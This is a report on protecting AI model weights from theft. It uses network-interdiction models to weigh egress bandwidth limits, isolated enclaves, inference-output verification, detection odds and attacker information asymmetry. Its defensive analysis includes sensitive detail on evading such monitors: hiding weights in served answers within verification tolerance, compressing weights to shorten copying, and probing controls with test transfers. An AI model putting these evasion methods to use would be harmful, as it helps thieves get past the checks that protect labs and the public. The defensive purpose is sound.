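The effort also gives a rare public indication of how much interdiction can disrupt an AI company's research. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed the affected work case by case. In mid-August, a significant number of projects involving its Astra models were still waiting to move to the new environments. The formula's rₖ would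 have to include this lost research time, which could easily outweigh the price of the equipment.

### Designs with fewer exits

Several groups have proposed building data centres with fewer arcs instead of guarding the arcs of an existing network.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes an isolated network, the SL5 Network, with two boundaries. The outer boundary removes every arc to external networks. The inner one, around each weight enclave, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. It can only lengthen arcs, because researchers outside an enclave still have to send in code and receive results. An enclave contains the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. It may run only software that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively.

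The SL5 Network can span several sites. Every connection between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. The second device adds its full length to the route only if the attacker has to defeat each one separately. If both came from the same supplier, a single flaw could defeat both, and the second would add almost no length.

The rules for enclaves are stricter. Each enclave must be in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. To move more data out of an enclave than its limit allows, a company has to carry the data on encrypted physical media, so the highest-capacity route out is a storage device that someone carries. A stolen device is useless without the key, so the length of this arc depends mostly on how well the company protects its keys and on the people who handle them. Thiergart and colleagues want operations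 on weights to require two authorised people.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this design could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that sites might exchange results once a day on physical media. Fast network connections between enclaves would avoid the problem, but the researchers do not know whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices on it.

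RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, hardware devices that let data pass in only one direction. In the interdiction model, a diode removes one of the two arcs in an ordinary two-way connection. A diode that admits users' questions cannot carry weights out. The answers still have to leave, so diodes can reduce the number of exits but cannot eliminate them.

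RAND considers the technology proven enough to start detailed design and prototyping now. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other purposes.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, make similar choices for a data centre that must withstand a state attacker. Their service can tolerate delays and interruptions, runs fixed software with no networking, accepts few physical inputs and has minimal staff on site. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If they are right, a company facing such an attacker would gain more from redesigning its network than from choosing which arcs of the existing one to guard.

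*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the smallest boundary, a proposed device called a secure weight module. The module would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside tamper-resistant hardware, with only a minimal interface for running the model and perhaps a few other functions. In the interdiction model, the source would have a single outgoing arc, and every network route would begin with it. That arc would be an ideal chokepoint, provided that the hardware worked as intended and no other copy of the weights existed.

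None of these designs describes how AI companies generally work today. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group that wrote the SL5 draft, current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5. The documents differ a good deal in how close they are to working systems:

| Source | What it describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
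| AWS | Central inspection of outgoing traffic | Available to customers |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Outgoing traffic blocked by default | In use in 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Stronger isolation of research systems | Partly in place in August 2026 |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Common layout and security gaps | Draft analysis of existing kinds of site, with recommendations |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Isolated network with weight enclaves | Proposal, preliminary draft |
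| RAND, 2026 | Isolated site for running models | Proposal, ready for detailed design |
| *AI Security Priorities* | Secure weight module | Proposed device |

### Which exits can a company close?

Based on these documents, the next table sorts the common exits by what a defender can do to them. The second column applies to a site that sells access to a model, and the third to a site that follows the SL5 draft.

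| Way out | Site that serves the public | Isolated site |
|---|---|---|
| Customer interface | Must stay open, but the company can lengthen it | Does not exist |
| Gateway for updates and downloads | Removable in part, by allowing only listed destinations | Removed |
| Private links to outside services | Removable one by one, if the company can do without the service | Removed |
| Bulk transfer node | Can be lengthened, or removed if the site needs no bulk transfers | No outside connection |
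| Links between sites | Can be lengthened by encryption, but slowing them is costly | Allowed with two encryption devices, but never directly between enclaves |
| Management network | Can be lengthened, but removing it is impractical | No outside connection |
| Physical media | Can be lengthened by requiring approvals | Must stay open for large transfers out of an enclave |

The first row makes the greatest difference. OpenAI said in 2024 that models have to be accessible online to be useful, whether for services like ChatGPT or for research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, notes that frontier companies protect their models by serving them through the cloud. The customer interface gives customers answers without giving them the weights, but the company has to keep an exit open to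 send those answers.

Suppose a site has four ways out, and an intruder would need 5 days of work to use the transfer node, 8 for the update gateway, 14 for the management network and 30 for the customer interface. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the company could close the first three. Closing them in that order raises the shortest route from 5 days to 8, then 14, then 30. The company can't close the customer interface, because that is how it earns its money. If better filtering can lengthen that route to at most 45 days, egress controls can't raise the shortest route at the site above 45 days, whatever the budget.

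Every cut at this site includes an arc that the company will not remove. At an isolated training site with the same first three exits and no customer interface, closing those three would complete a cut. The company would still have to deal with physical media and people who can enter the building, neither of which appears on a map of network connections.

### One model, several copies

Isolation protects weights only while every copy stays isolated. A company that releases a model has to put the weights on the machines that serve it, and those machines have an open exit. The standard way to represent several copies is to add an artificial source with an arc of length zero to every machine that holds one, so that the thief's shortest route is the shortest route from any copy. If a thief needs 200 days to steal weights from an enclave but 45 days to steal the same weights from a serving site,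 the enclave does not add to the model's 45 days of protection.

Copies of the weights can exist in many places. Companies regularly save checkpoints during training to avoid losing weeks of work in a crash, and the Foundation for American Innovation describes each checkpoint as a portable copy of the model. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become less common.

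Other organisations hold some copies of the weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI models on one of the laboratory's supercomputers. NVIDIA proposes hosting models on customers' premises, with hardware protections that leave the developer in sole control of the weights. A copy at a secure laboratory may be harder to steal than the developer's own, but each new location adds a source with its own exits, which the developer may not be able to inspect or guard.

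An enclave therefore makes the most sense for models that a company has not released or uses only internally. For a model it sells to the public, the company would do better to start with its serving sites and any stray copies, since a thief would probably start there.

### What the companies do not publish

A defender could not calculate an interdiction plan for a real AI company from these documents. They do not give any company's network layout, number of exits, exit capacities or list of permitted destinations. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was intentionally withholding the details of its detection systems. Its 2026 account describes what the new controls should achieve but not how the network is connected.

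Companies publish some technical details about their internal traffic. In *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*, OpenAI released a protocol for moving data between chips, developed with several hardware makers, so that others could use it. But a protocol only describes how machines exchange data. It does not show which machines a company has connected or where its network meets the outside world.

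Companies have good reason for this secrecy, because a published map would help thieves as well as researchers. An interdiction plan would not depend on secrecy, since it already allows for an attacker who knows the network. However, outsiders cannot check whether a company has found its chokepoints, or whether a control it describes publicly covers every exit or only one.

The company's own map may be wrong too. The calculation leaves out any unrecorded exit, so the resulting plan will look better than it is. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes an existing NIST control that requires an organisation to test regularly whether data can get out. Such tests could reveal an arc missing from the map, which a better optimisation method cannot do.

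## How much time does a limit on outgoing data buy?

A company that has to keep an outgoing connection open can still limit how much data leaves through it. This control suits model weights because they are much larger than ordinary answers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the average user of a text-only model receives ten pages a day. That is roughly 30 kilobytes, so one terabyte of weights is as much data as 33 million such users receive in a day. A limit high enough to serve a company's customers can therefore still be far too low for a thief to copy the weights quickly.

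### Size divided by rate

The basic calculation is a division:

> days needed to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ amount of data allowed out per day

A thief needs one day to move one terabyte out if the limit is 1,000 gigabytes per day, and 200 days if the limit is 5 gigabytes per day. In the interdiction model, tightening the limit this much adds a delay dₖ of 199 days to the arc, which stays open.

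The delay depends on how much data the thief is stealing. Under a limit of 5 gigabytes a day, a 5-megabyte file gets out in less than a minute and a half. A bandwidth limit therefore does almost nothing to protect passwords or a document that explains how the company trains its models.

As in the flow models, the relevant rate is the total across a complete cut. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server may send 5 gigabytes a day, together they may send 50 terabytes a day, and the attacker can extract a one-terabyte model in about half an hour.

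A limit on total outgoing data has to be high enough to let legitimate traffic through. If a service has 300 million users who each receive ten pages of text, it sends out about 9 terabytes a day. Any limit that allows this would also let out a terabyte of weights in under three hours. The weights are far larger than the answers one customer receives, but not larger than the answers all customers receive together. The protection their size gives will also shrink as models send out more than text. Brown and colleagues consider users who also receive an image and half an hour of speech every day, and a possible future in which models talk to people over live video.

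But a thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out the customers' answers, and customers would notice. To avoid this, the thief would have to hide the data inside the answers, which is slower and leaves traces that a defender can look for.

### What Anthropic has adopted

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its weights. The limits slow copying and help to reveal it. When unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights, security systems can block the traffic. The announcement did not give the permitted rate.

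Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full report behind the announcement, describes the company's limits on outgoing data as experimental. Most of its other main controls followed established practice at security-conscious organisations. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had significantly compromised its other systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, but it did not claim to have reached that goal.

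Anthropic also called the work "a forcing function" because it made the company find out how data was leaving its internal systems and bring those flows under control. This may be as valuable as the delay. Setting a sensible limit requires knowing which connections exist and how much data each one normally carries, and an interdiction model needs the same information. The work was still unfinished in 2025. Anthropic's next steps included reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them.

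Anthropic still relied on bandwidth limits in 2026. In its February risk report, it listed them first among ten notable controls and said they make large-scale theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the next report again listed ten controls, including bandwidth limits. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known weakness.

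Anthropic designed this set of controls to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders without special access, roughly the attackers covered by RAND's SL3. It has consistently said that states using new methods of attack and insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights are out of scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. A bandwidth limit might still slow them down, but Anthropic does not promise this.

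The weights are also in several places, and a thief can choose among them. In February 2026, Anthropic's major models ran on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as on its own service. In 2025 Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent security controls. It listed nine kinds as examples, from audit logs to penetration tests, but did not mention bandwidth limits. According to the August summary, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it starts using new computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

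Anthropic originally described bandwidth limits as a step towards isolated networks, with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually become necessary. In May 2026, its Frontier Safety Roadmap was sceptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years, when Anthropic thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not include matching physical security. Until isolated environments are in general use, bandwidth limits have to protect weights on networks with outside connections.

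### A limit that does not depend on detection

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets a stricter requirement for a bandwidth limit than Anthropic does. Under control SC-7(10), the hardware cap around each weight enclave has to make theft impractically slow even if nobody ever notices the attempt. The draft also calls for monitoring and a response team, but it relies on the cap to protect the weights if those fail.

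Using hardware matters because an intruder who takes over the machine that enforces a software limit could raise that limit.

SC-7(10) explicitly assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the organisation needs other controls. The draft leaves each organisation to choose a rate based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

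The limit might have to be very strict. The draft assumes an adversary who is prepared to spend years, so suppose an organisation wants a one-terabyte model to take three years to copy. The organisation can then let out about 0.9 gigabytes a day, or 85 kilobits per second, which is enough for a little over 2,000 tokens of plain text per second. In nacicankaya's estimate of data-centre traffic, a single unit of 256 chips produces 385,000 tokens per second.

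This would be hopeless for a public chatbot. It could also be awkward for the draft's main use case, a company whose models do its AI research, because such a company would want a great deal of output from them. The draft suggests several ways to manage with less:

- Put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary.
- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.
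- Combine results inside the enclave and send out only what people need.
- Have the protected model write high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out.

Each of these lets the company set a lower limit without losing as much useful work. The drawbacks are that the company has more machines to protect inside the enclave, and researchers have less to look at when they want to know why the model gave a particular answer.

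The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. According to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it, so their inclusion does not commit either company to such a limit.

### The chance of staying undetected

If the limit is not strict enough to make theft impractical, its value depends on what happens while the thief is waiting. Brown and colleagues model this with one more formula. Let *p* be the chance that the defender detects the thief on any given day, and *T* the number of days the copying takes. Then

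> chance of finishing undetected = (1 − p)ᵀ

The thief's daily chances of avoiding detection multiply, as the chances on successive arcs do in the reliability model. At a 1% chance of detection per day, a thief has a 99% chance of finishing undetected if the theft takes one day and a 13% chance if it takes 200 days. The defender would catch half of the thieves who need 200 days within the first 69 days.

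| Chance of detection per day | 1 day | 30 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 97% | 82% |
| 1% | 99% | 74% | 13% |
| 5% | 95% | 21% | Less than 0.01% |

The limit and the monitoring are therefore effective only together. If the chance of detection is 0.1% per day, a thief delayed by 200 days still has a good chance of success. Raising the daily chance to 5% helps little without a delay, because the thief nearly always finishes before being detected.

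Brown and colleagues keep *p*, the daily chance of detection, fixed for simplicity, but it probably depends on how fast the thief copies. Sending a terabyte in one day is conspicuous, so the true chance of getting away with it may be well below 99%. A slower copy is less conspicuous. If halving the speed also halves *p*, then copying for 200 days at 1% a day and copying for 400 days at 0.5% a day both give the thief about a 13% chance of escaping detection. If *p* always fell in proportion to speed, a tighter limit would make the theft take longer without making it riskier.

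Extra days raise the thief's risk when something can expose the intrusion regardless of how much data is moving. For instance, an administrator may replace the compromised server, or an audit may find an account that should not exist. A company that relies on a low data limit would do well to schedule both often.

The formula also assumes that the defender knows *p*. Suppose instead that the monitoring is equally likely to catch 2% of such thefts per day or to be unable to detect them at all. The average chance of detection on the first day is still 1%, but after 200 days the thief has a 51% chance of being undetected, compared with 13% in the simple model. Nearly all of that 51% comes from the case in which the monitoring cannot detect the theft, where waiting does not increase the thief's risk of being caught. Making the copy take 400 days would barely help. Running a harmless test transfer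 to see whether anyone notices would be much more useful.

Detection also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft:

- A fast theft is over before people can intervene.
- An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a response team time to investigate and stop it.
- A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value.

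How quickly a stolen model loses value depends on what the thief wants it for. If a thief started copying GPT-5.6 Sol on its release in July 2026 and the copy took 200 days, it would finish in early 2027, long after OpenAI had produced stronger models. A rival company would gain little from it by then. Someone who wanted a capable model without safeguards might not mind its age, because it could still do everything it could do in July.

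### Checking that the answers are genuine

A thief who hides weights inside answers to customers stays within the limit and doesn't send an unusual volume of data. Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence for this case. They assume that the attacker completely controls the server that runs the model and can change any answer before it leaves.

The defence relies on a language model's output being much more predictable than it looks. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. If the company records the seed, it can later run the same model on the same request and get almost exactly the same answer. If a server altered the answer to carry stolen data, the result would be text that the model probably would not have written with that seed.

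The system works in three steps:

1. A gateway outside the attacker's control records every request, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server picks a random sample of these records and checks each answer against a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates when the differences are too large.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing one, because the server can test all the tokens in a single pass instead of producing them one at a time. The server also needs to check only a small sample of messages. Suppose a service sends out a terabyte of text a day as 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each, and 1% of them have been altered to carry stolen data. A random sample of 100,000 messages, or 0.02% of the total, would include about 1,000 of the altered ones.

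The two runs never match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are computing. A small share of tokens can therefore differ even on an honest server, and an attacker can hide data in that variation. Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most data that could get out this way. They tested four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers to carry hidden data without setting off the check.

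This makes the theft at least 200 times slower. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that copying a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. (They write "1000Gb", which usually means gigabits, but the one-day estimate is right only for gigabytes.) They regard the 0.5% as a maximum and expect a real attacker to achieve less.

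The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but the body gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. The method scores answers token by token, so if the rate is per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens would set off five false alarms on average at the higher rate, and there would be one false alarm for every twenty such answers at the lower rate. Either rate would produce too many false alarms for a security team at a large service to investigate one at a time.

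The 200 days also depend on traffic volume. The check reduces only the usable share of the outgoing data, so a busier service still leaks faster. If the service with 300 million users sends out 9 terabytes a day, the same 0.5% would let a terabyte out in about 22 days.

The guarantee also covers only one exit. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nothing leaves the server except through the gateway, and that the attacker cannot tamper with the records, predict which answers the company will check, or compromise the checking server. If any of these assumptions is false, the calculated limit no longer holds. In the interdiction model, the method adds a lot of length to the customer interface arc but none to any other arc, such as one through a poorly guarded transfer node. The method is still valuable because the company has to keep the customer interface open.

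### Adding up weak evidence

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) addressed false alarms. They found that honest servers produced at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of answers, depending on the model, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless. But a patient thief may leave too little evidence in any single answer to justify an alarm, so the defender has to combine evidence from many answers.

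The method keeps a running score that starts at 1. The company first measures how often answers from an honest server contain each kind of mismatch, from the easily explained to the very surprising. The score then rises when surprising mismatches are more common than they were on the honest server, and drifts down when they are not. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200.

The threshold of 200 comes from a theorem in probability. If the score's expected value does not grow on honest traffic, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in the initial measurement brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% rate per token or per answer, which would keep producing false alarms for as long as the service runs.

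Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four models. Against an attacker who did not know the seed, it flagged all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for every model, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it flagged none of the matching honest streams. The token-by-token rule from the earlier paper flagged every honest stream and missed every attack. That comparison is a little harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine the scores, and the test flagged a stream at the first token their rule classed as dangerous.

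An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch. Detection then varied with the model and the speed of the leak, and the method missed some very slow leaks within the test's 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think such leaks may be too slow to steal a whole set of weights. A slow leak could still carry a small secret, as it could under any limit on volume.

The 1% guarantee holds only while traffic resembles the traffic the company measured. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, or engineers change the software that runs the model, the company may have to measure again. AI companies change their software often, so this could be a regular expense. Each round of measurement could also create a security weakness, because someone has to be sure that the server isn't compromised while they take the new measurements.

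Pooling evidence also changes the detection formula, because the score can build up over a long theft. The chance of detection may be much higher on day 100 than on day 1. For leaks that the method can detect, a constant *p* then understates how much a delay helps the defender.

Anthropic has begun to use the general approach. Keri Warr, who co-wrote both papers, works there. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks that the answers it serves to customers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which makes tampering visible. Signing has revealed one harmless glitch so far. Anthropic has not published detection rates for the prototype, and the published tests used much smaller models than the ones it sells, so how well the method works at that scale is not public.

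### What if the weights can be made smaller?

All these estimates divide the size of the weights by a transfer rate, but that size is not fixed. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could make a small model's weights at least 16 times smaller with little loss of performance.

If the same holds for a frontier model, a limit on outgoing data would also delay a thief for only one-sixteenth as long. The 200-day copy would take 12.5 days, and at a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 13% to 88%. The strict hardware limit would delay the thief for 68 days instead of the intended three years.

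The limit still works, but the company has to base it on the smallest copy that would be useful to a thief, not on the size of the original file. To get back to 200 days, it would have to cut the allowance from 5 gigabytes a day to about 0.3. An enclave with little outgoing traffic might manage this. A public service could not cut its total that much without turning customers away, and would have to rely more on checking its answers. But if checking slows the theft 200-fold and the thief shrinks the copy 16-fold, the theft takes only 12.5 times as long as it would with neither.

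Nobody outside the companies knows how small a useful copy of a current frontier model could be. Brown and colleagues saw signs that larger models can be compressed further than smaller ones, so a cautious defender should not treat a factor of 16 as the maximum.

They also studied ways to make weights harder to shrink or harder for an intruder to find, and considered both promising. They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that helps the owner prove where a stolen copy came from. It is cheap and fairly robust. It may deter a company that would have to use the stolen model in public, but it does not delay the theft.

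## What changes when the attacker learns, misjudges or moves again?

A thief who needs months to copy a set of weights has time to study the company's defences, and the company has time to notice the thief. The basic interdiction model omits both possibilities. The defender acts once, then the attacker, who sees every control, takes the best remaining route and the game ends.

Assuming such a capable attacker makes the model's answer useful, because the answer is then a guaranteed minimum route length if the map and the lengths are right. Once a plan is in place, every route is at least as long as the shortest one, so an attacker who doesn't know the network or overlooks a route can only do the same or worse. In the road example, with the bridge closed, every smuggler's trip takes at least seven hours, however well informed the smuggler is.

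The guarantee covers only one trip, and it assumes that every control works as planned and that the attacker can't change the network afterwards. It may also be too conservative, because a different plan might do much better against an attacker who makes mistakes.

In *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and colleagues, 2010), for instance, the attacker moves at random but tends towards the shortest path. The model can represent a defender's incomplete knowledge of the attacker. It is harder to solve than the basic model, so the paper uses a heuristic based on betweenness centrality, a measure of how many paths through the network use a given connection. A plan that performs well on average against a randomly moving attacker may leave a short route open for one who knows where to find it. Most other ways of exploiting an attacker's ignorance carry the same risk.

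### When the attacker has the wrong lengths

In *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Information*, Bailey and Bayrak (2008) gave the attacker and defender different information about the network. The attacker picks the route that is shortest by its own figures, and the defender measures that route by the defender's figures. This makes the program nonlinear, but Bailey and Bayrak converted it into a linear mixed-integer program like the one for the basic model. In their computational tests, the defender achieved longer routes than when both sides had the same information.

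A small example shows where the gain comes from. Three separate routes lead out of a network, and the defender can close one.

| Route | True length (days) | Attacker's estimate (days) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 |
| B | 12 | 11 |
| C | 20 | 12 |

| What the defender closes | Days spent by an attacker who trusts the estimates | Days spent by an attacker who knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 10 |
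| A | 12 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 10 |

In the basic model, the defender closes A, which guarantees that the attacker needs at least 12 days. A defender who knows the attacker's mistakes closes B instead, and the attacker takes the 20-day route, believing that it takes 12. But if the attacker gets better figures, they can use A, which is still open and takes 10 days, the same as with no closure.

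A plan that exploits the attacker's mistakes also requires the defender to know what the attacker wrongly believes about each route. A company probably knows its own network better than an outsider, but it is much less likely to know which of its exits a foreign intelligence agency has overrated. Against an insider, it may have no information advantage.

*Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) studies an attacker who uses machine learning to estimate lengths from past data about similar networks. It compares two ways to train the model. Prediction-focused learning minimizes the errors in the estimated lengths. Decision-focused learning scores the estimates only by whether they lead to the right route, and it usually gives better decisions when nobody is interfering.

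Interdiction can reverse that advantage. Suppose two routes have true lengths of 10 and 14, and the decision-focused model estimates 10 and 30. The attacker still picks the shorter route, so training does not correct the second estimate, although it is badly wrong. Now the defender adds 6 to the first route. The true lengths are 16 and 14, but the attacker compares 16 with 30 and stays on the first route, which is 2 longer than necessary. An attacker using a prediction-focused model with estimates of 11 and 13 would have compared 17 with 13 and switched.

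In Hartmann and Naghizadeh's tests on grids and a real transport network, ordinary decision-focused learning often did worse than prediction-focused learning. Their remedy, training the model on networks that already contain interdictions, restored decision-focused learning's lead. On small networks, random interdictions were about as useful for training as the worst possible ones. On large networks where the defender can guard only a few arcs, random interdictions rarely include the arcs that matter, so training on worst-case interdictions can be more effective, though it takes much more computing.

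The defender in this study is unusually well informed, knowing both the true lengths and the data needed to reconstruct the attacker's model. Even so, the defender loses much of the advantage once the attacker has practised against defended networks. Anyone who can build a simulated company network can practise this way, so a defender shouldn't expect an attacker's misjudgements to last.

### Controls the attacker cannot see

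An attacker may know the network perfectly but not know where the controls are. Baycik and Sullivan (2019) studied this case. In their model, the defender hides the interdictions but chooses positions that will still be effective if the attacker discovers some of them. They solved the problem with a version of Benders decomposition and tested it on random grids and on networks without loops. They used it to compare the risky assumption that the attacker discovers nothing with the conservative assumption that the attacker discovers everything.

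Take separate routes of length 10, 12 and 20, and a defender with two checkpoints that each add 8. If the attacker can see them, the best plan puts one on each of the two shorter routes, which raises the shortest route to 18. If the attacker can't see them, the defender can put both on the shortest route. The attacker takes it, expecting a length of 10, and pays 26. (This assumes that the attacker can't turn back after meeting the first checkpoint.)

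| What the attacker finds out | Both checkpoints on the shortest route | One on each of the two shorter routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 18 |
| The position of one checkpoint | 12 | 18 or 20 |
| The position of both | 12 | 18 |

Secrecy helps because an attacker who doesn't know about the controls won't avoid them, so the defender can put them all on one route. This also makes the plan fragile. An attacker who learns about either checkpoint will switch to the second route, which has none, so learning about one does as much damage as learning about both. Under the more cautious plan, the attacker's path length never falls below 18. A partial leak can even help the defender, since an attacker who hears only about the checkpoint on the first route switches to the second, where the path length is 20.

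A defender who cared only about the average would choose the secret plan if the chance of a leak were below about 57%. Using the average is reasonable for drug smuggling, where many loads cross the border and the police hope to stop a good share, but it suits model weights badly because one successful theft is enough. Employees also have to install, maintain and respond to the controls, and any of those employees could reveal their locations.

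A company can still choose controls that would work in the open and then hide them anyway, which costs nothing in the model.

### Controls that work less well than advertised

The next assumption to go is that each control adds the length the defender expects. Punla-Green, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Uncertainty*, consider a defender who doubts the manufacturer's figures for a sensor and an attacker who believes them. Their model has three levels:

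1. The defender places the sensors.
2. The attacker takes the best route according to the advertised figures.
3. An imaginary third player weakens the sensors in the way that hurts the defender most.

The third player can make a few sensors fail badly or many fall slightly short, but can't make them all fail completely at once. An exact formula gives the worst case for any route within those limits. Punla-Green and colleagues use it to reduce all three levels to one optimization problem that commercial software can solve.

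Their smallest example has two routes. Without sensors, the attacker escapes detection with probability 1 on the upper route and 0.8 on the lower one. A sensor, if it works, halves the probability on its route.

| Where the sensors are | Chance of escape if the sensors work | Chance of escape in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Upper route only | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With both sensors installed, the attacker prefers the upper route, where the probability of escape is 0.5, against 0.4 on the lower route. The defence then depends entirely on the upper sensor, and if it fails, the attacker is certain to escape. The cautious defender therefore leaves the lower sensor uninstalled. The attacker then takes the lower route and escapes with probability 0.8, whether or not the upper sensor works.

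The advice to leave a working sensor unused depends on the attacker believing the advertisement. An attacker who found out that the upper sensor was broken would take the upper route under either plan and be certain to escape. Punla-Green and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fits poorly where the traveller can see conditions on the day, as on a road. They intend it for networks where looking again just before the attack would not improve the attacker's estimate. A patient intruder inside a company can probably test some controls, for example by sending a harmless file and seeing whether anyone reacts.

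Their larger experiment is more useful because it shows how moving one sensor can make a plan less vulnerable to sensor failure. It uses a simplified road map of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 nodes and 76 arcs. The attacker starts from any of ten outer junctions and heads for one near the centre, and the defender has five sensors. Under the ordinary plan, the attacker has a 19.8% chance of escape if every sensor works, but 39.7% if the one sensor on the chosen route fails. Moving a single sensor raises the first figure to 24.2% but lowers the second to the same level, because the attacker now prefers a route with no sensors on it.

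When Punla-Green and colleagues looked at each starting point separately, the method gave no improvement for two of the ten. For those two, the defender couldn't avoid depending on one sensor. They suggest looking for ways to make that sensor more reliable. The same probably applies to an AI company's customer interface, which has to stay open and may depend on a single gateway. Rearranging the other controls wouldn't remove that dependence, so the company would have to make the gateway more reliable.

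The extra caution adds computing time. On random networks of up to 200 nodes, the program took less than two seconds on average when the defender had five sensors. With twenty sensors and 200 nodes, five of the twenty test cases reached the time limit before finishing.

### A defender who learns from the attacker's route

*Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information* (Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré, 2016) drops the assumption, made so far, that the defender knows the whole network. The defender starts out knowing only part of it and faces the attacker over repeated rounds. In each round the defender blocks up to *k* known arcs, and the attacker, who knows the whole network, takes the shortest route left. The defender sees that route, adds its arcs and their lengths to the map, and plans the next round.

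The road example shows how this works. Suppose the police can close one arc a week and start with no map:

| Week | What the police close | Smuggler's trip (hours) | What the police learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 3 | The highway |
| 2 | The highway beyond the bridge | 4 | The old road, which uses the same bridge |
| 3 | The bridge | 7 | The mountain road |
| 4 and after | The bridge | 7 | Nothing new |

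Fully informed police would have closed the bridge from the start and made the smuggler spend 7 hours every week. The police fell short of that by 4 hours in the first week and 3 in the second. Researchers call this shortfall regret. Total regret reaches 7 hours after the second week and then stops growing.

Borrero and colleagues proved that this is typical of a simple policy, which always blocks the most damaging arcs on the current map and assumes that any arc of uncertain length is as long as it could be. The policy reaches the best full-information plan after a finite number of rounds, and the defender can tell when it has. An incomplete map can only make a plan look better than it is, so once the smuggler's actual trip is as long as the map predicted for the best plan, no better plan exists. The bounds in Benders decomposition work in the same way, except that the attacker's replies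 are calculated rather than observed.

According to the same work, no policy is best on every network, but any policy outside this family does strictly worse than some member of it on at least one network. *Sequential Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Learning* (2019) extended the approach to a broader class of problems, in which the defender may also have to learn the attacker's resources and capabilities.

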